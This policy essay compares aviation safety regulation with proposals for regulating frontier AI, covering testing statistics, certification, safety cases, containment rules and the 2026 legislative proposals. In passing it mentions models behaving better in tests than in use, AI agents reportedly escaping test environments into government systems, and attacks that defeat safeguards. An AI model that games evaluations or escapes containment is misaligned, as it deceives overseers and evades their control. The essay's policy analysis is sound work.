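Some of the work of securing and testing a frontier model is similar from one company to the next. This partly answers Coglianese and Crum's objection to fixed rules, though AI as a whole may be too varied for them.

Aviation had technical rules long before it had safety management. Food safety offers some precedent for regulating management first. The USDA required safety plans in 1996 and proposed further limits on bacteria in ready-to-eat meats, such as cold cuts, in 2001. But the USDA already had inspectors in the plants and laboratory tests for the bacteria. An AI regulator would have to build up its expertise and testing methods while it regulated management, or it would have little to base technical rules on.

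### What has happened since 2024

By August 2026, three American states had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), a policy group that wants binding federal rules. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argued that a company could help by trying out policies that regulators might later make compulsory. California's SB 53 has, to some extent, made such policies compulsory.

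The companies are also trying to influence future regulation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal law. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI released its proposal in June 2026, in the same week that its chief executive met congressional leaders.

Specific rules have been much slower to arrive. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments. The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that developers face strong government intervention without the detailed rules that were supposed to follow the principles.

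According to Lawfare, the executive branch was actively considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, which could write such rules faster. Its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, who could appeal against its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The organisation could use the companies' technical knowledge, which regulators lack. The main danger is that the companies would write rules to suit themselves, so the supervisor would need enough expertise to notice.

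## Can frontier AI get technical standards and design approval?

A limit on the risk from an AI model is useful only if the developer can show that the model meets it. The most direct way to do this is to test the model many times and count the failures. This works for common failures but not for the rare catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks cover.

### What testing can show

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests. If the trials are independent and represent real use, the chance of passing *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which that chance is below 5%. The limit is where the two are equal:

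(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Failure rate to rule out | Testing needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 requests | 3,000 requests |
| 1 in a million requests | 3 million requests |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need 4.7 million requests instead of 3 million to show that the rate is at most one in a million.

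A large developer can run three million test requests if software can judge the answers. But at one failure per million requests, a service that handles a billion requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day. That is tolerable if the failures are wrong dates, but not if they are working instructions for a nerve agent. Three billion hours of testing is not feasible, because a thousand machines running day and night would need about 340 years.

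Aircraft makers avoid this problem by testing parts and reasoning about the whole system. To show that one flight-control channel fails no more than once in 100,000 hours, a manufacturer needs 300,000 test hours without a failure, which 100 units can accumulate in about four months. Engineers then argue from the design that two channels will not fail together. For software, they rely on a rigorous development process under DO-178C.

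An AI developer could try to combine safeguards in the same way. Suppose a model wrongly answers 1% of dangerous requests, and a separate classifier misses 1% of them. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets through. But a user who disguises an attack as routine programming may get past both, and then the second safeguard adds little.

Attackers also make it impossible to choose representative trials. Birds don't adapt to an engine's design before they hit it, but people study AI safeguards to find ways around them. If one phrasing in a trillion defeats the safeguards, three million random trials will almost certainly miss it. The measured failure rate would be correct for random phrasings, but anyone who found the one that works could use it every time and publish it. The more useful measure is how much effort a skilled attacker needs. Testers can report that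 they spent 1,000 hours without success, but no formula converts those hours into the chance that somebody with a different idea will succeed.

Developers also keep changing their models, and a test result applies only to the version tested. An aircraft maker can often trace which parts a modification affects and repeat only the relevant tests, but nobody can do this reliably for a retrained neural network. Some models can also distinguish a test from ordinary use, so even an unchanged model may behave better in tests than in later use.

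### Statistical certification

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a way to support much stronger claims with fewer tests. An authority sets the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. A tester then samples the system's behaviour within that range, without needing access to its internal workings.

The main tool, RoMA, starts from an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. The tester makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare, and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can use the curve's centre and width to estimate how often a score would be high enough to cause an error. A second tool repeats the process for many photographs and averages the results.

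The certified error rate depends mostly on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. A few thousand samples are enough to draw the curve, and if an error requires a score six standard deviations above the centre, the curve puts the error rate at about one in a billion. But those samples are unlikely to include any score close to an error. Suppose that one altered copy in a million triggers a completely different response. A sample of 5,000 would include such a copy only about once in 200 attempts, so the scores would usually still look like a bell curve, and the certificate would understate the failure rate a thousandfold. The paper acknowledges that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

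Researchers tested the method on cases where they could also calculate the right answer. On networks of 300 neurons, designed for aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. With language models and random typing errors, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The estimates were still close, such as 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%. That is good accuracy for ordinary errors, but the 0.17-percentage-point gap is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

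The paper's worked example is a car's emergency braking system. It adopts aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and divides it among glare, lens damage and sensor noise, but gives no measured results. It also notes that a developer can calculate the necessary number of samples in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that bounds the error in an average. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, that number is:

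ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

A computer that checked a million photographs a second would need about 73,000 years. The developer would also have to convert the resulting failure rate per photograph into a rate per hour.

RoMA deliberately leaves out attackers, who are the source of much of the danger from frontier models. It looks more useful for narrow products with modest limits, such as a camera that must recognise pedestrians in poor light. The division of labour is worth keeping for frontier AI too, because it prevents a developer from choosing the acceptable failure rate after seeing the results.

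### Safety cases

A safety case relies on argument and evidence and need not produce a single probability. In 2024, research groups led by Joshua Clymer and Marie Buhl proposed using safety cases for frontier AI, partly because other dangerous industries already used them. The UK's AI Security Institute then drafted examples, including an argument that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

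The main criticism comes from specialists in safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Engineers traditionally start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Safety cases for AI mostly concern the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the bird-strike test is only one part of the evidence. An AI developer that relies on tests before release is mainly arguing that it looked for problems and found none.

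The difference matters for a model that is very capable in biology. A case written at release might include evidence that testers could not get the model to help make a pathogen. A fuller one would also cover whether the developer removed dangerous material from the training data, who made that decision, and what evidence would lead the developer to reconsider it. If the testers missed something, having removed that material might still give some protection.

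Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example that links test evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. A safety case should explain why the evidence supports the claim, since a model that fails a test may succeed with better tools or a more skilled user.

Practice has since moved some way towards what they want. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to release. But OpenAI's own committees oversee those decisions, whereas British offshore operators had to persuade a regulator, which could compare their arguments with established engineering practice.

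Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they reject a proposal to turn successful safety arguments into hard standards. They want safety cases to remain flexible. But the FAA handled new flight-control technology case by case for years and then put what it had learned into general rules. An AI regulator could likewise publish an argument it had accepted, for example about how to isolate a dangerous test, and still let developers propose alternatives. Without such published arguments, each reviewer has to start from scratch, and two developers may face quite different demands for the same risk.

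### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators have a smaller version of this problem. DO-178C's method of tracing code to requirements does not work for a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends on numbers set during training, and nobody can match each one to a requirement.

Early research tried to replace this tracing with mathematical proof. Researchers proved that the networks in ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system, would give acceptable advice for every input within a specified range. A proof covers the rare inputs that testers would miss. But it requires full access to the network, and *Bounding the Black Box* puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, far below the size of a frontier model.

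A proof also requires a precise statement of what to prove. For collision avoidance, engineers can specify that the system must not report a clear path when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. There is no comparable formula for "does not help anyone build a weapon", because the same chemistry answer may help a student or a terrorist.

SAE and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards in the United States and Europe, formed a joint group on machine learning in 2019. The group was still drafting its main standard in 2025. EASA, the European regulator, issued guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists or works with a crew, and proposed formal specifications in November 2025. The 2024 guidance assumes that a network stops learning before approval and that the applicant defines the conditions in which the network will operate.

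These are favourable conditions for writing a standard, because the network performs one task, stays fixed, and takes its inputs from known sensors. If experienced standards bodies need more than six years even under these conditions, a full technical standard for general-purpose models is unlikely to arrive soon.

Engineers can also put a simpler system around a network they cannot fully verify. A monitor might detect that the weather is outside the approved range and switch to a conventional controller. The engineers then need strong evidence about the monitor and the controller, and less about the network. No simple fallback can do a frontier model's work, but a developer can still limit what the model can access.

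### Special conditions for frontier models

An AI authority could adapt the FAA's special conditions by identifying a model's new capability and writing a requirement for that model alone. It would have no accepted level of safety for the model as a whole, but it could compare parts of a developer's work with existing standards. For example, governments already have rules for protecting military secrets, so an authority could require equally strong protection for a model whose theft would be as damaging. This approach suits requirements for how a developer stores and tests a model, but is less helpful for deciding what the public may do with the model after release.

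For public release, the authority could compare a new model with tools that people already have. As the argument over Fable 5 showed, this lets the accepted risk creep upwards if each model only has to match the last. The authority could prevent this by comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date. For example, it might require that a model give a novice no more help with a nerve agent than the search engines and textbooks of 2022 did.

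That requirement would be hard to test. Researchers would have to compare groups of people on harmless but similar tasks, which takes time, and the authority would have to justify its choice of date. But a developer would know in advance what it had to show, and critics could dispute the comparison. The authority would also have to be able to change a condition that proved inadequate, as the FAA changed one after the 787's battery failures.

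### Operating rules that regulators could write now

Operating rules often take less knowledge to write than design standards. A regulator can require airlines to carry 45 minutes of extra fuel without calculating how likely each flight is to run out. Similarly simple rules are possible for some dangers from frontier AI.

Isolating hazardous tests is the best candidate for a technical standard. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems in 2026. The committee lists enforceable containment among the gaps it wants British policy to address. OpenAI now believes that frontier developers should train models without live internet access. It has cut its research clusters off from the internet, and it looks for weaknesses by having its strongest models try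 to escape.

A regulator could turn this into a rule. Developers would have to test a model's hacking ability on systems with no route to the public internet, and someone outside the project would have to check the isolation before each series of tests. An inspector could verify compliance from network settings and logs, even if experts disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

The rule would make some tests less realistic, because a copy of the internet is never complete. It also could not apply after release, since customers want agents that can use real websites. OpenAI warns that developers should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models, so a good rule would also require monitoring.

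Another candidate is a delay before a developer uses a new model to improve the next one, to give human researchers time to study the new model first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested about 60 to 90 days in his essay of 30 November. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the delay would apply to models with a large gain in capability, and the authorities could extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it can still use the model for security and safety research.

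| Possible rule | What an inspector would check | What the regulator must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate hazardous tests from the internet | Network connections, settings and logs | Which tests are hazardous |
| Wait before using a new model to improve its successor | Dates and records of use | How large a gain in capability triggers the wait |
| Hire outsiders to attack the developer's own defences | Their findings and the repairs | How capable the attackers must be |
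| Report an escape from a test environment | Logs and the time of the report | Whether to include failed attempts |

Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules for narrow, well-understood problems, and the first and last rows fit that description fairly well. All four would bind a developer whatever its risk assessment concluded. They would form a small baseline for the developer's conduct, but would not determine how dangerous a model the developer may release.

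### Who would write the standard, test the model and block it

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in June that the United States regulate frontier AI much as the FAA regulates aviation. Developers would submit models to technical testing and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards. Amodei had earlier favoured transparency laws because the form of the risks was unclear, but he argued that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules.

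The legislative proposal that accompanied his essay is more cautious. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would have developers test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. An independent evaluator would examine the developer's models and publish a review of its risk report. An agency could act if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked sufficient access, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

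In aviation, by contrast, FAA engineers or their designees compare the evidence with published requirements. Under one of Anthropic's options for preventing overreach, the AI regulator could not rely on its own assessment of risk; the developer or evaluator would have to find the risk "significant", which Anthropic does not define. Two evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and there would be no written standard for deciding which was right.

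Amodei's five principles of November would extend government control to training and internal use. Developers would have to assess risks at those stages, government bodies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. The authorities could also block a model that did not meet safety and security standards appropriate to its capabilities, but the principles do not include the standards themselves.

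*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, is clearer about who should write the standard. The American standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards for each level. Examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. The proposal cites the levels the government already uses for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories.

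It allows six months to publish the AI levels, which seems optimistic. Officials can classify a nuclear facility partly by how much radioactive material it holds, but they have no equally direct measure of how much a model would help an attacker. They might publish the levels on time and still lack reliable tests for assigning models to them.

| Proposal in 2026 | Who writes the standard | Who tests or checks | Power to block or punish |
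|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Unsettled, with "significant" risk undefined | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps only through the courts |
| Amodei's five principles, November | Unsettled | Government or licensed outsiders | The authorities can block training, internal use and release |
| Hazard scale, November | NIST and other federal agencies | Examiners inside the companies | Penalties for companies that hide known risks |

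OpenAI's June blueprint differs from Anthropic's proposal on blocking releases. Khan points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint could not stop one, and that policymakers would have to do much of the work of creating thresholds and the institutions to apply them.

Other proposals concern who would write the rules. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by industry, and in September the legal scholar Stavros Gadinis proposed an independent one. Aviation's experience with DO-178C suggests that industry involvement is acceptable if a public authority makes the final decision. An independent body would have fewer conflicts of interest but more trouble recruiting, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers.

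Governments have started to make their own plans. UA.News's *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a state report that recommends mandatory standards. Licensed organisations would turn the standards into test procedures, and officials could halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The legislature would have to approve these proposals. Australia announced a frontier AI regulator on 10 November, but according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government had not yet specified which companies and models the law would cover.

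California's proposal comes closest to separating the jobs as aviation does, because one body would set the requirement and another would work out how to test it. But it too needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* lists the definition of harms and acceptable risks as the first gap.

### Objections to a regulator or standards body

#### Capture by the largest companies

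Critics on the right and the left suspect that the leading developers would shape the rules to suit themselves. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan opinion article, argues that the outside evaluators would come from a safety movement with close ties to Anthropic. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warned of a weak federal law that legitimises the industry and prevents states from passing stronger ones. They cite Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support. It provided for optional audits, but many campaigners had wanted to ban police from using the technology.

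Some evidence supports their concern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state AI bills that became law were mostly modest ones that reflected existing industry practice, while the strictest bills failed. This does not prove capture, because legislators may have chosen measures they knew were workable.

Anthropic opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement. It also suggests that evaluators could have no financial interest in the developer, that a common fund could pay them, and that the government could assign the best-rated ones at random. These measures would prevent a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, but evaluators might still think alike if they had trained together or moved between the same few organisations. A regulator would need some engineers of its own, as the FAA's supervision of Boeing also suggests.

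#### Political control

An official with the power to block dangerous models can also use it against a company the government dislikes. The treatment of Fable 5 made this a practical concern. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four listed risks and add protections against political favouritism. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court, and that it should treat equally capable models alike.

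Each protection has a drawback. If the agency can act only on an evaluator's finding, it cannot stop a danger that the evaluator missed. California's proposed emergency order would avoid this problem by taking effect at once, with judicial review afterwards. A published standard would also help, because a court could check whether officials had applied the same requirement to everyone. Without one, the court may have little evidence beyond the officials' word that the model was dangerous.

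#### Delay

The FAA took 14 years to turn its expert groups' work on system safety into a revised rule. An AI standard that took as long would describe models nobody used any more. Review could also keep people from getting models they need, including ones that help defend computer systems.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends starting with safeguards that already have consensus and strengthening them with experience. This is feasible for isolation and incident reporting, where a first version can be short. Reviewers could also delay a model less by starting their review while it is still being trained, much as the FAA set requirements for the Boeing 787 airliner years before it carried passengers.

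Some critics think the proposed delays are too short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If no test could show that such a system was safe, a faster approval process would not help. A strict standard could have the same effect as a ban, because a developer without evidence of safety would not get approval.

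#### False confidence

A premature standard may be worse than none if people mistake compliance for safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, doubts that a law could define a risk report well enough to make it hard for an unwilling company to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its own policy alongside it. He also thinks mandatory tests would achieve little if a bad result had no consequences.

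Even familiar safeguards may lack evidence. According to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*, the Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, calls an AI "kill switch" a metaphor, not a proven engineering solution. Researchers still have to establish whether anyone can safely shut down a deployed system and what evidence would show that they can. If a regulator required a kill switch today, developers might all install one without anyone knowing whether it worked.

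A regulator can limit this danger by certifying only what it has checked. If an inspector confirms that a test cluster has no internet connection, the certificate should state that fact without describing the model as safe. It should also give the date and the equipment, and expire when the developer changes the network.
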